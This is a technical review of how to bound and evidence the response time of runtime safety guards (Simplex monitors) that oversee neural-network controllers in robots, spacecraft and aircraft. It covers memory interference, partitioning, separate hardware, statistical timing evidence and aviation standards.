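Percentiles can leave out the rare delays that matter most to a guard. *Preview-Based Relative-Motion Control of an Insertion Tool for Neural-Thread Placement* (2026) gives times for a small QP that controls a tool for inserting fine threads into pulsating tissue. The mean was 40.8 microseconds and the 95th percentile 45.8, but the longest run took 660.6. *GDEV-AI* (2026) calls the timing of image-recognition networks on a recent server processor deterministic because the median was 24.8 milliseconds and the 99th percentile 25.0, but these figures don't show how long the slowest 1% of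 runs took.

A network can also have rare delays of this kind. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) reports that a network running under Nvidia's TensorRT software took 1.2 milliseconds on average and at most 3.9 milliseconds over 500 runs. The same network averaged 171 milliseconds under ONNX Runtime on the machine's main processor. A network's latency figure therefore means little without the name of the software that ran it.

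### Spacecraft measurements since 2024

Dunlap and colleagues planned to repeat their tests on radiation-hardened processors, which are usually slower. Some of the same researchers have since tested a network in orbit. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe how it pointed a small satellite's sensor at its target while keeping the sensor away from the Sun. Ten pre-flight tests on the spacecraft's processor, connected to a simulation, showed that the network had to send commands less often so that the satellite could settle between manoeuvres. The paper gives no timings for the guard and leaves its performance to future work.

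The satellite network in *LeLaR* (2025) took about 38 milliseconds per run, roughly 1,500 times as long as the one on the Unibap, although its file was only 105 kilobytes. The network ran without an operating system, and its programmers had made no special effort to speed it up. It was still fast enough, because the satellite needed only one command a second.

An engineer can roughly estimate a network's run time on a new processor by counting operations. *Neural Costate Guidance for Autonomous Cislunar Low-Thrust Trajectory Generation* (2026) uses this method because workstation timings include setting up each call and running Python code between calls. A run takes about two operations per weight, so the inspection network needs about 140,000. At the radiation-hardened GR740's peak of 250 million floating-point operations a second, the network would take 0.56 milliseconds. It would take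 longer in practice, since real programs run well below the peak. Counting operations can't give a maximum run time for the discrete filter, because nobody knows how many its longest search would need.

### A fast guard with an inaccurate model

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex guard on a physical robot. The robot, meant for tasks such as delivering parcels, must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Every 50 milliseconds, the guard predicts where the proposed command will take the robot and checks whether a simple path-following controller could bring it back from there.

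Most of the computation happens before the robot drives. A laptop took about 100 minutes per backup controller to compute the recoverable states for paths of different curvature. While the robot drives, the guard estimates the curvature of the path ahead, selects the matching sets of states and checks that the predicted state lies in all of them. It has one or two backup controllers to try and doesn't need a solver.

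Over 81,749 decisions, a little more than an hour of driving, the guard took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most. The maximum is about 8 per cent of the control period but almost 150 times the mean. Trying a second backup controller or a few more sets would hardly explain such a large difference. Jäger and colleagues did not find the cause. They call their latency analysis preliminary and recommend a formal study of the gap.

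They nevertheless conclude that the guard is practical on "resource-constrained embedded platforms", but their robot had an Intel Core i7-12700TE, which is far more powerful than the processors that phrase usually describes. The timings also come from runs in which they injected faults into the driving commands. A neural network drove the robot only in three later runs, so the maximum of 4.13 milliseconds doesn't show how long the guard might take while a network is using the same memory.

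On the physical robot, the guard's main problem was its model of the robot's motion. Jäger and colleagues first simulated a robot that exactly obeyed the equations used to compute the recoverable states. In 4,000 runs, they reversed the steering command for three seconds, and predicting one control step ahead was always enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path. They then tried a more detailed simulation, with slipping wheels and sensor noise, and finally the robot itself. The table gives the greatest distance from the path in any run.

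| Prediction | Idealised simulation | Detailed simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (50 ms) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (250 ms) | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (500 ms) | not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (750 ms) | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The guard's equations assume that the robot reaches each commanded speed and turning rate immediately, but a real robot needs time to change its motion, and its wheels can slip. Because the guard predicts only 50 milliseconds ahead, it can approve a command that takes the robot too far for the backup controller to keep it within the limit. A faster guard would not have helped, because at the test speed of 1 metre per second the robot moves only about 4 millimetres in 4.13 milliseconds, while the error in the model let it stray more than 11 metres.

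Predicting further ahead makes the backup controller take over earlier. Predicting ten steps ahead was enough in the detailed simulation, but on the physical robot the version with two backup controllers broke the 1-metre limit three times in 43 interventions. Fifteen steps kept the robot within the limit in every test. This margin comes from trial and error, with between 4 and 11 interventions for each combination of controller and curvature. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the calculation done in advance, so that a proof could replace the tuning.

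The guard can also misestimate the path's curvature. It fits a circle to up to 61 points along the path, which smooths out noise but can underestimate how sharp a bend is. It may then check the robot's predicted state against the wrong sets.

Jäger and colleagues used a prediction of 12 steps for the three runs with a neural network, a setting they had not tried in the earlier tests. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the guard intervened about once per run, for about a second at most. Gao and colleagues warn that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. In these runs, the network drove well most of the time, so the guard's model had little effect on how closely the robot followed its path.

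## Sharing a chip with the learned controller or using a separate one

A guard and a neural network can run on different cores, exchange no data and still delay each other, because the cores and accelerators of an embedded chip usually share one main memory. The bound of 4,658 cycles for the 64-inequality guard allows 60 cycles for each cache miss, which is enough only if nothing else is using the memory at that moment. An engineer can limit how much the network uses the memory, or move the guard to hardware that doesn't share memory with the network.

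### How a network slows a program on another core

*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured the effect on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer for running AI models locally. Its 20 CPU cores and its GPU share 128 gigabytes of memory. The CPU ran four routine jobs for a robot: mapping nearby obstacles, matching points in laser scans, estimating distances from pairs of camera images and searching the robot's stored memories. These jobs took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when a language model was generating text on the GPU. The same test showed no slowdown on a server with an H200 GPU, which has its own memory.

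To generate one token (a word or part of a word), an 8-billion-parameter model of the kind they used reads about 15 gigabytes, while each robot job moves at most 1.6 gigabytes per run. The GPU can also have thousands of memory requests waiting at once, which delay the few from the CPU. Zhang and Ma confirmed this with a program that read memory one item at a time. Its average read took 126 nanoseconds when the GPU was idle and 284 when the GPU was reading heavily. The share of reads that missed the cache hardly changed, and a program that used no memory ran at full speed, so the slowdown came from waiting for memory, not from lost cache lines or a slower core.

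At these averages, the guard's 64 misses would take 18 microseconds instead of 8, which hardly matters when the guard has 5 milliseconds to run. The programs that supply its observations read far more data. If the warehouse robot took 50 milliseconds to process an image instead of 20, its reaction time would rise from 100 to 130 milliseconds, still under its limit of 158.

A small network may not cause this delay. On the DGX Spark, a CPU program could read about 150 gigabytes a second when the GPU's data fit in the GPU's own 24-megabyte cache, but only about 86 when it didn't. The 280-kilobyte spacecraft network of Dunlap and colleagues would fit easily.

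### Memory banks and the worst case

The worst case is much worse than these averages. Memory chips consist of banks, which can work in parallel, but each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. Switching to another row takes about 60 nanoseconds. If every request asks for a different row of the same bank, the memory delivers one 64-byte cache line per switch, or about 1,070 megabytes a second. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, measured this worst-case rate on two Raspberry Pi models, a Jetson Orin AGX and an Intel desktop. The Jetson's memory has a peak rate of 204.8 gigabytes a second but delivered only 1.04 in this test. Newer memory has more banks, but each bank is hardly any faster.

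They then ran a program that read a large array on one core while three other cores generated memory traffic to slow it down. On the Raspberry Pi 5, the program took 88 times as long when the other cores all wrote to a single memory bank, even though they wrote less than 440 megabytes a second, under 3 per cent of the memory's peak rate. The program slowed least when the other cores read from all the banks, although this used the most bandwidth. Low memory traffic is therefore not evidence that a guard is safe from interference.

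These were deliberate attacks, and Sullivan and colleagues first had to work out which addresses belong to which bank. Ordinary programs spread their requests more evenly, so a neural network is unlikely to concentrate its requests this way by accident, though malicious software on the same chip could do it on purpose.

If each of the guard's misses took 88 times as long, the guard would need about 3.4 milliseconds instead of 47 microseconds, which would still meet its 5-millisecond deadline. The motor filter of Wabersich and colleagues has much less spare time. It uses up to 28 microseconds of its 150-microsecond period, so running a little over five times slower would make it late even if nothing else ran during that period.

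### Power and heat

The cores and the GPU also share a power supply and a cooling system. When a chip gets too hot or draws too much power, it lowers its clock speeds, so a busy network can slow the guard even if the guard does not access memory. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) moved its tests of several networks from a Jetson Orin Nano to the larger AGX because power was a limiting factor on the smaller board. The usual remedy is to set a fixed clock speed, but when Zhang and Ma set a limit on the DGX Spark's CPU clock, the machine accepted the setting without applying it.

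A core can also slow down when it has too little work. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026), one network took 89 microseconds when it ran 1,000 times a second and 228 microseconds when it ran 400 times a second, because the core slowed down between runs. A guard that runs briefly every 20 milliseconds is also a light load, so engineers should time it at the rate it will run in use.

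### Priorities, cache partitions and bandwidth limits

The table lists the main remedies, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Remedy | What the guard gets | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time priority | The core whenever it needs it | Caches, memory, power |
| Cache partitioning | Part of the shared cache | Access to the cache, memory, power |
| Memory-bandwidth limits | Less competition for memory | Memory banks, power |
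| Hypervisor with separate domains | Its own cores, devices and memory areas | The hypervisor, the memory hardware, power |
| Core with private memory | Fast memory that nothing else uses | Connections to devices, clock, power |
| Separate microcontroller or DSP | A whole processor | A link, the power source, often sensors |
| Programmable logic | A circuit with no operating system | The power source, often sensors, sometimes the chip |

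Raising the guard's priority solves the simplest problem, competition from other programs on its core. In the fusion study, a network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when four other programs competed for its core. Giving it a real-time priority, so that Linux ran it ahead of them, fixed this. But priority has no effect on memory requests from other cores or a GPU.

Cache partitioning stops other cores from evicting the guard's data. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues tested it in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) on three chips whose hardware can divide the shared cache into quarters. One core ran a vision program while another tried to slow it down by reading, writing, modifying or prefetching between 8 kilobytes and 8 megabytes of data. The table shows the worst slowdown on the Rockchip RK3568, a chip with four small cores and a 512-kilobyte shared cache, for a program that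 tracks objects in video.

| The other core | No partition | Tracker has a quarter | Tracker has half | Tracker has three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Modifies | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Prefetches | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Writes | 1.59 | 2.80 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Partitioning usually helped, but not against a core that wrote whole cache lines. These chips can send long series of writes to memory without using the shared cache, so the partition did little to limit that core's writes and left the tracker with less cache. A partition can also increase the traffic to memory, because a program misses more often when it has less cache. On the RK3588, which has a larger shared cache, the tracker never slowed by more than about 10 per cent, with or without a partition.

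Cores still share parts of a cache when it is partitioned. Like main memory, a large cache consists of banks, and requests for the same bank have to queue. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes attacks that exploit this queuing and proposes a separate limit on each core's requests to each bank.

Pradhan and colleagues also found that programs whose data fitted in their core's private caches needed no partition, because they hardly slowed down. The guard's coefficients take up only 2 kilobytes, so if the guard has a core to itself, they can stay in that core's private cache from one run to the next. On some chips, though, evicting a line from the shared cache also removes it from the private caches, so another core can still evict the guard's data.

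A memory-bandwidth regulator such as MemGuard restricts the other programs by counting each core's memory accesses and stopping the core for the rest of a fixed period once it has used up its budget. The budget has to be very low if all the accesses might go to one bank. In a four-core processor simulated by Sullivan and colleagues, keeping a protected program's slowdown to about 10 per cent required limiting the other three cores to 53 megabytes a second. At that rate, a language model that reads 15 gigabytes per token would need nearly five minutes for each token.

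Their regulator counts the accesses to each bank separately. With eight banks, a program that spreads its requests evenly can use eight times the bandwidth, while an attacker who concentrates on one bank is still limited to 53 megabytes a second. Ordinary programs ran 5.74 times as fast on average as under a single limit, and the protected program took at most 13 per cent longer than when it ran alone. The regulator added less than half a per cent to the processor's area, but it has to be built into the chip, and existing regulators do not distinguish between banks.

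The DGX Spark has no counters for memory traffic and no way to restrict it, so even the ordinary kind of limit is unavailable. Zhang and Ma tried indirect methods. Halving the number of GPU processing units that the model could use shortened the typical CPU job by only 9 per cent. Pausing the model whenever a CPU job was running came too late, because the GPU first had to finish the token or image it was processing, which could take 70 milliseconds for a token and 285 for an image. The worst-affected job missed 85 per cent of its deadlines.

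Their own scheduler, Ripple, divides the model's work into single layers, each of which reads a known amount of data. It learns from past runs how much each gigabyte of GPU traffic delays each CPU job, and calculates how much the GPU may read before that job finishes:

allowance = (deadline − time without interference) / delay per gigabyte

For example, if a job needs 20 milliseconds, has a deadline of 30 milliseconds and is delayed by 4 milliseconds for every gigabyte the GPU reads, the GPU can read at most 2.5 gigabytes while the job runs, about a sixth of what it reads to generate one token. Ripple was the only method in the tests that consistently kept missed deadlines below 2 per cent. For a job that runs ten times a second, 2 per cent is one miss every five seconds. That may be good enough for mapping obstacles, but a guard needs a stronger guarantee, and an estimate learned from past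 runs can't provide one.

### Two domains under a hypervisor

A hypervisor can combine several of these measures. The most complete recent example is the Simplex system from Nesti and colleagues at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies. Its hypervisor, CLARE, divides the chip into two domains. The "rich" domain runs Linux and the neural network, and the designers assume that anything in it may fail or be attacked. The "safe" domain contains the backup controller and the safety monitor, which selects the controller whose commands are used. Each domain has its own cores, memory area and devices, and CLARE also partitions the cache and reserves memory bandwidth.

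The safe domain controls the sensors and motors that matter for safety. It writes the machine's state to one shared memory area for the network to read, and the network writes its command to another. If the network stops or falls behind, the monitor finds no new command and switches to the backup controller.

Nesti and colleagues first tested the design on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The chip had four ordinary cores, three running Linux and one running a small real-time operating system called Erika. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. To check whether the backup controller could still recover, the monitor combined the two angles and their speeds into a vector **x** and computed **x**ᵀ*P***x**, where *P* is a fixed 4×4 matrix. The backup could recover from any state in which this value was below 1. The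 monitor switched to the backup when the value reached 1 and returned control to the network only once it had fallen below 0.1, which kept the system from switching back and forth. When someone pushed the rod hard enough for the network to lose control, the backup regained it.

The check takes the same few multiplications every time. The table gives the shortest and longest times over 10,000 runs.

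| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Send the state to the network | 1.7 µs | 3.7 µs |
| Read the network's command | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
| Compute the recovery check | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Choose the controller | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Full exchange, including the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

The longest observed times for the safe domain's steps add up to only 13 microseconds. The exchange with the network once came within 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond limit, and 10,000 runs at this rate cover only 40 seconds. A late command from the network would be harmless, because the monitor would detect that it was missing. The safe domain's times matter more for safety, but they are also observed maximums rather than guaranteed bounds.

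The Simplex method also requires the monitor to check the state that the next command will lead to, but this monitor checks only the present state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in theory push the rod beyond recovery. They left this check out because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

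The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Both domains ran Linux and ROS 2, but the safe domain used a reduced Linux without internet access. Every 100 milliseconds, the safe domain measured the distance to the nearest obstacles with a laser scanner. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second in the outermost of three distance zones and to 1 metre a second in the middle one, and it stopped the rover in the innermost. A person then had to confirm the stop before the network could drive again.

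The rover stopped in time when it drove straight at an obstacle at close to its top speed of about 3 metres a second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover weaved from side to side, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it finished the course. Exchanging a 64-byte message between the domains took 10 microseconds or less in over 99 per cent of 10,000 trials.

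These tests show that the switching works. They are weaker evidence that the hypervisor protects the guard from interference, because the networks were tiny. The pendulum's had 769 parameters, about 3 kilobytes, and the rover's had about 10,000. Both would fit in a core's private caches or close to it, and would put little load on the shared memory. None of the tests flooded the memory with requests, as Sullivan and colleagues did. Nesti and colleagues leave a thorough timing analysis with larger networks to future work. (Three of the seven authors have shares in Accelerat, the company behind CLARE, and work for it or sit on its board.)

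Partitioning also took a lot of work. The rover's scanner and its internet connection both needed an Ethernet port, and its motors and camera both needed a USB port, so the designers had to divide the ports between the domains. ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and the safe domain needed two of the four cores. Verification seemed feasible because the guard was a small program, which is no longer true when it depends on Linux, ROS 2 and a hypervisor.

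### A processor or circuit of its own

A guard can avoid most interference without a second chip if it runs on a core with private memory. Chips like the one used for the pendulum also contain two Cortex-R5 cores, which Arm designed for real-time work. Each can read code and data from memory attached directly to it. The 64-inequality guard would fit in that memory, and its bound of 818 cycles would then depend very little on the network. Only the guard's inputs and output, a few words per run, would cross shared connections. The core would still depend on the chip's clock and power supply.

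Running the guard on a separate microcontroller or DSP removes the remaining competition for memory on the chip. The methods for simple processors then apply to the whole guard, and the engineer no longer has to account for which model the larger computer runs. A cheap chip with no cache may therefore support a stronger timing guarantee than a reserved core on a fast chip.

*The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) moves the entire guard out of software. Earlier Simplex systems ran both controllers and the decision module as programs on one computer, so even a backup controller that had been proved correct stopped when the operating system crashed or the processor failed. The System-Level Simplex Architecture leaves only the complex controller on the processor and implements the backup controller and the decision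 module as circuits in dedicated hardware. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes this hardware as an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure.

In normal operation, the processor sends its commands to the FPGA, which passes them on if the machine will stay recoverable. If the operating system freezes, the commands stop or become outdated, but the FPGA's circuits keep running and the backup takes over. The machine therefore keeps operating, whereas a watchdog would stop it. This matters when stopping is dangerous, as in the two cases Bak and colleagues chose, an inverted pendulum and a heart pacemaker. The pendulum stayed under control when they injected faults into the controller's software and the operating system. For the pacemaker, they compared the design's safety guarantees with those of an earlier model.

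A circuit's timing is also easier to determine than a program's. A circuit has no instructions to fetch or branches to predict, and the designer sets how many clock cycles it takes. With eight multipliers, for example, it could test one of the guard's inequalities in every cycle and finish all 64 in under a microsecond at 100 MHz. This timing advantage disappears if the circuit has to read its coefficients from memory it shares with the network.

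The circuit can still be wrong, so Bak and colleagues generated it automatically from a checked description of the system. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, also used model checking, a method that examines every state a design can reach, to verify the decision logic in an industrial case study. An optimiser with many iterations is much harder to turn into a circuit than a few comparisons, so a circuit suits the simpler checks best.

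Mohan and colleagues extended the design to detect malicious software. Their FPGA also times the complex controller and treats unusual execution times as a sign of intrusion. On a pendulum, it could detect timing changes of 0.6 microseconds. Detection this fine requires a controller with very regular timing. The execution time of Dunlap and colleagues' spacecraft network varied by more than 130 microseconds between runs on the Unibap, so the same detector would either raise constant false alarms or need a much wider tolerance. The FPGA protects the machine even without this detector, but only if attackers can't reprogram the FPGA. Mohan and colleagues assume that only trusted engineers update it, and never remotely.

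### The case against separation

Separate hardware costs money and adds size, weight and power consumption, which Nesti and colleagues wanted to reduce. But a single microcontroller adds little to a warehouse robot. These drawbacks matter most when the guard needs as much equipment as the controller it checks.

Another way to recover from a software crash is to restart the computer. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) designed a controller that keeps the machine safe through a full-system restart on one off-the-shelf processor, even when a neural network normally drives the machine. This design doesn't need a second chip, but the machine must be able to stay safe for as long as the restart takes. Restarting also can't repair a broken processor or stop the network from slowing the guard once both are running again.

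A second chip needs a link to the first, which adds delay. The pendulum system sent its status data to a computer over a serial line at 115,200 bits a second. Such a line typically uses ten bits per byte, so the guard's eight inputs, at four bytes each, would take 2.8 milliseconds to send, more than half of the guard's 5-millisecond allowance. If the guard had its own sensors, only the two command values would cross the link, taking 0.7 milliseconds. Faster links shorten this, but any link can lose or corrupt messages, so the guard needs a time limit for each command and a way to recognise damaged ones.

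Sensors are the expensive part of a separate guard. If the guard instead gets the machine's position from the learned controller's computer, a fault there can make a dangerous command look safe, and interference can make the position out of date. The rover's laser scanner produces about 300,000 points a second, which is a lot of data for a small microcontroller. In Nesti and colleagues' system, the safe domain reduced these points to three distances. A cheaper guard could use a simple rangefinder, but it would detect less and need larger safety margins.

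Sharing one sensor between the learned controller and the guard saves money but gives them a shared cause of failure. The rover's network and guard relied on the same scanner. If the scanner had overestimated the distance to an obstacle, the network might have driven the rover towards it and the guard would have allowed it. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults. A second sensor of the same type wouldn't fully solve the problem, because both sensors can miss a glass door.

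A mechanical fault can also defeat both the guard and the backup controller. If a brake is worn, the guard will misjudge the stopping distance, and the backup controller may fail because its designer proved it safe for a machine with working brakes.

The guard's chip and the learned controller's chip usually share a battery too. If a GPU suddenly draws more current and the voltage drops, both chips may restart at the same time. A separate regulator or a small backup battery can keep the guard running, though the motors may still have no power. Some brakes are closed by a spring and need a powered magnet to hold them open, so the warehouse robot would stop if its battery failed. A drone has no equivalent and falls if its motors lose power, even if the guard is still running.

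## Judging a claim that the guard always answers in time

Suppose an assessor is told that a guard always answers within 5 milliseconds. That limit could be based on any of four kinds of evidence. Suppliers may label all four "worst case", but each relies on different assumptions.

| Evidence | What must be true | How it fails | What the failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static bound | The loop limits, processor model and analysed program match the real machine | Someone supplied a wrong limit, or the model leaves out a delay | A run takes longer than the bound |
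| Measured maximum plus a margin | The margin covers the gap between the longest test run and the WCET | The tests never triggered the slow case | Months of normal times, then one several times longer |
| Hybrid of measured blocks and analysed paths | Every block of code ran at its slowest at least once in the tests | Some blocks ran only under easy conditions | The estimate rises when someone adds new tests |
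| Extreme-value estimate | Runs in use follow the same statistical pattern as the test runs | A slow case has a cause that was absent from the tests | An overrun that should have been a one-in-a-billion event |

### Four kinds of evidence

Only a static bound can prove that a guard always answers in time, but the proof depends on facts that people enter by hand. Gustafsson and Ermedahl, in *Experiences from Applying WCET Analysis in Industrial Settings*, describe five case studies, one of which used AbsInt's analyser on Enea OSE, an operating system for products such as phones and aircraft. The routines were only 78 to 143 instructions long, yet each needed between 10 and 33 manual annotations, and it took discussions with the system's designers to find the loop limits. The analysts also assumed typical settings and left out error-handling code, so the bounds hold only for those settings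 and only when no errors occur. A guard with such a bound might answer late if a sensor fails.

A single run that exceeds a static bound disproves it, so an assessor should also ask for measurements. Agreement with a simulator is weaker evidence. In the same study, the analyser's bounds averaged about 5 per cent above a simulator's times, but both came from software models of the processor, so the comparison couldn't show which was right.

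Engineers who rely on measurement usually add a margin to the longest observed time, as Gustafsson and Ermedahl put it, "in the hope" that the WCET lies below the total. Rapita Systems, a company that sells timing tools, gives 20 per cent as an example. The 64-inequality guard takes 818 cycles when its coefficients are in the cache. A 20 per cent margin would raise that to 982, far below the 4,658 cycles the guard can take when they are not in the cache.

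Adding a margin of 20 per cent to the time measured at idle can be too little even for normal use. Saleab, Sax and colleagues (2024), in *Low-level memory and timing analysis of flight code for unmanned aerial systems*, timed the controller of an electric vertical take-off aircraft. The controller took about 1.3 times as long in simulated flight as it did idling without sensor data, and 1.6 times as long with the caches switched off.

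Wilhelm and colleagues warn that, on processors with timing anomalies, it is unsafe to assume that any one starting state is the worst, so emptying the cache before every test doesn't solve the problem. Forcing the program down its slowest path is more useful. In another of the case studies, on controllers for welding equipment, the analysts altered some branches so that the program followed the worst path static analysis had found. Otherwise they could hardly have told which path they had timed, because their only indicators were three lights on the microcontroller.

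A hybrid tool measures each block of code separately, takes the longest time for each and adds these times along the slowest path. In the 64-inequality guard, one test takes 12 cycles, or 72 if it waits for a cache line. If the measurements include that wait even once, the tool counts 72 cycles for every test and reports 64 × 72 + 50 = 4,658 cycles, although no run may have come near that total. If the cache held the coefficients in every run, the tool reports 64 × 12 + 50 = 818 cycles.

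Loop counts can cause the same problem. Rapita's RapiTime, the tool Saleab and colleagues used, took each loop's maximum repeat count from the tests. Suppose the guard stops at the first violated inequality, and every test command violated one of the first ten. Such a tool would report at most 10 × 72 + 50 = 770 cycles, even if the tests had included cache misses.

Saleab and colleagues collected the data for their hybrid estimate while the controller was idle, although they had found that it takes longer to run in flight. Part of the controller repeats a calculation until it converges, and this may take more repetitions in flight than it ever did in the idle tests. They also recommend leaving the measuring code in for flight, because without it the aircraft would run a different program from the one tested.

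An extreme-value estimate extrapolates from the longest runs. The engineer divides the runs into groups, keeps the longest time from each and fits a curve to these maxima. Statistical theory says which shapes the curve can take if the groups are large and the times are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. For one common shape, the Gumbel distribution, the time that a group's maximum exceeds with a small probability *p* is about

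μ + β ln(1/*p*)

where μ is a typical maximum and β measures the spread. Suppose the guard's coefficients stay in the cache, small delays from interrupts vary its time, and groups of 100 runs give μ = 900 cycles and β = 10. With *p* at one in a billion, the estimate is 900 + 10 × 20.7 = 1,107 cycles. At 100 runs a second, the guard should exceed this about once in 32 years. But the first time the learned controller fills the cache with its own data, the guard may take 4,658 cycles.

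The curve can fit the measured times very well and still miss a cause of delay that never occurred in the tests. An assessor can check whether the times form separate clusters, and whether the estimate changes much when the engineer fits only half the data, but neither check can reveal such a cause.

### What 10,000 runs without an overrun show

Suppose the supplier ran the guard 10,000 times and it never exceeded its limit. If each run has a probability *p* of an overrun and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. At 95 per cent confidence, the test rules out every value of *p* that would make the result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value it can't rule out satisfies

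(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0002995, or about 3 in 10,000. At 100 runs a second, that rate means 0.03 overruns a second, or one about every 33 seconds. The guard may be far better than this, but the test doesn't show it.

If one of the 10,000 runs overran, the upper limit on the overrun rate rises to about 4.7 in 10,000, or one overrun every 21 seconds. The calculation for no overruns also applies when the supplier quotes the longest observed time as the guard's time limit. Up to 3 in 10,000 later runs may take longer than that, and the calculation does not show how much longer.

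If a guard completes a large number of runs without an overrun, the highest overrun rate that the test has not ruled out is about 3 divided by the number of runs. This limit equals one overrun per third of the test's length. The parcel robot of Jäger and colleagues made 81,749 decisions in about 68 minutes, all within its 50-millisecond period, so the test supports a rate of no more than one overrun every 23 minutes. To show that a guard overruns less than once a year, the supplier would need three years of testing without an overrun, or a month on 36 identical machines.

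Even these figures are too favourable if the runs aren't independent. At 100 runs a second, 10,000 runs take 100 seconds, and neighbouring runs have much the same cache contents, temperature and competing programs. Suppose the guard is slow only when the network is processing certain scenes, and each scene lasts about ten seconds. The test then contains only about ten independent trials, and ten trials without an overrun can't rule out overruns in a quarter of all scenes.

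### What the rules ask about timing

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software issued in 2011, calls for evidence about the WCET but doesn't specify which of the four methods to use. According to Rapita Systems, the standard's guidance requires the supplier to account for compiler and linker options and hardware features, and the final software summary must state the timing margins. A WCET figure from a build with different compiler settings is therefore not enough.

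Rapita Systems writes that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, also requires evidence on the worst-case execution time. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* distinguishes this from the worst-case response time, which engineers must also verify and which depends on how the processor schedules its tasks as well. If a guard takes at most 5 milliseconds to execute but other tasks can delay it by up to 20 milliseconds, its response time can reach 25 milliseconds.

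The guidance on multicore processors is more specific. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) in Europe and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) in the United States each describe a way of complying that the regulator accepts, though neither is mandatory. The American version covers chips with at least two active cores if the chip or any of its software belongs to one of the three most demanding of five assurance levels.

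Suppliers must generally identify every way in which programs on different cores can delay each other, and verify their remedies. They may determine the guard's WCET separately only if the chip's partitioning is robust or they show that they have handled this interference. Otherwise, they should determine it by analysis and confirm it by tests on the actual chip, with all the software running in its final configuration. At the lowest of the three levels, they can skip the interference analysis if the guard doesn't need robust partitioning, but then they must test everything together.

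One advantage of a guard is that its safety proof still holds after the network is retrained. Having to test the final configuration weakens this advantage. If the network can slow the guard down, engineers may still have to repeat the timing tests after retraining, particularly when the new network is larger and uses more memory.

The FAA guidance has two limits that matter for chips that run neural networks. It exempts some graphics processors controlled by another core, but only within a category of cores that share no memory or cache. As written, this shouldn't exempt a GPU that shares main memory with the guard, like the one Zhang and Ma tested. The guidance also doesn't cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once, because industry and regulators have too little experience with it. A supplier who uses it has to explain separately why the guard's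 timing is still predictable.

The FAA also suggests a "safety net" independent of the multicore chip to detect and handle its failures. A guard on its own microcontroller could fill this role.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers guards around functions such as neural networks. It was written mainly for drones, and ASTM still listed it as the active edition in March 2026. It requires designers to quantify the timing from sensor input, through detection of misbehaviour, to the end of recovery. This can include the time to select, start and switch to the backup controller, whose output must be ready when the guard selects it. A supplier who gives only the guard's execution time has therefore met only a small part of this requirement.

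The ASTM standard leaves out the integration of hardware and software, which is where caches and shared memory cause problems. It also requires the guard to meet the assurance level that a safety assessment assigns to it. An assessor therefore still has to turn to DO-178C and the multicore guidance for the evidence on execution time.

Rules for the learned controller itself are less settled. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and opened them to comment for three months (AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). A second proposal was due in 2026 (Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA told the trade publication Halldale that the framework would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and would bar safety-related systems from learning continuously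 (Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*). The bar on continuous learning would also help with timing evidence, because the network in service would be the one that was tested.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing joint guidelines for machine learning in aircraft systems, called ED-324 or ARP6983. In an August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the end of December 2026. An assessor should check the status of these guidelines and of EASA's proposals before relying on any draft.

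### Examining one published figure

Wabersich and colleagues state a worst-case execution time of 28.04 microseconds in the abstract of their motor-drive filter paper, but they call it "theoretical" only later in the paper. The claim depends on both an argument about the algorithm and assumptions about the processor.

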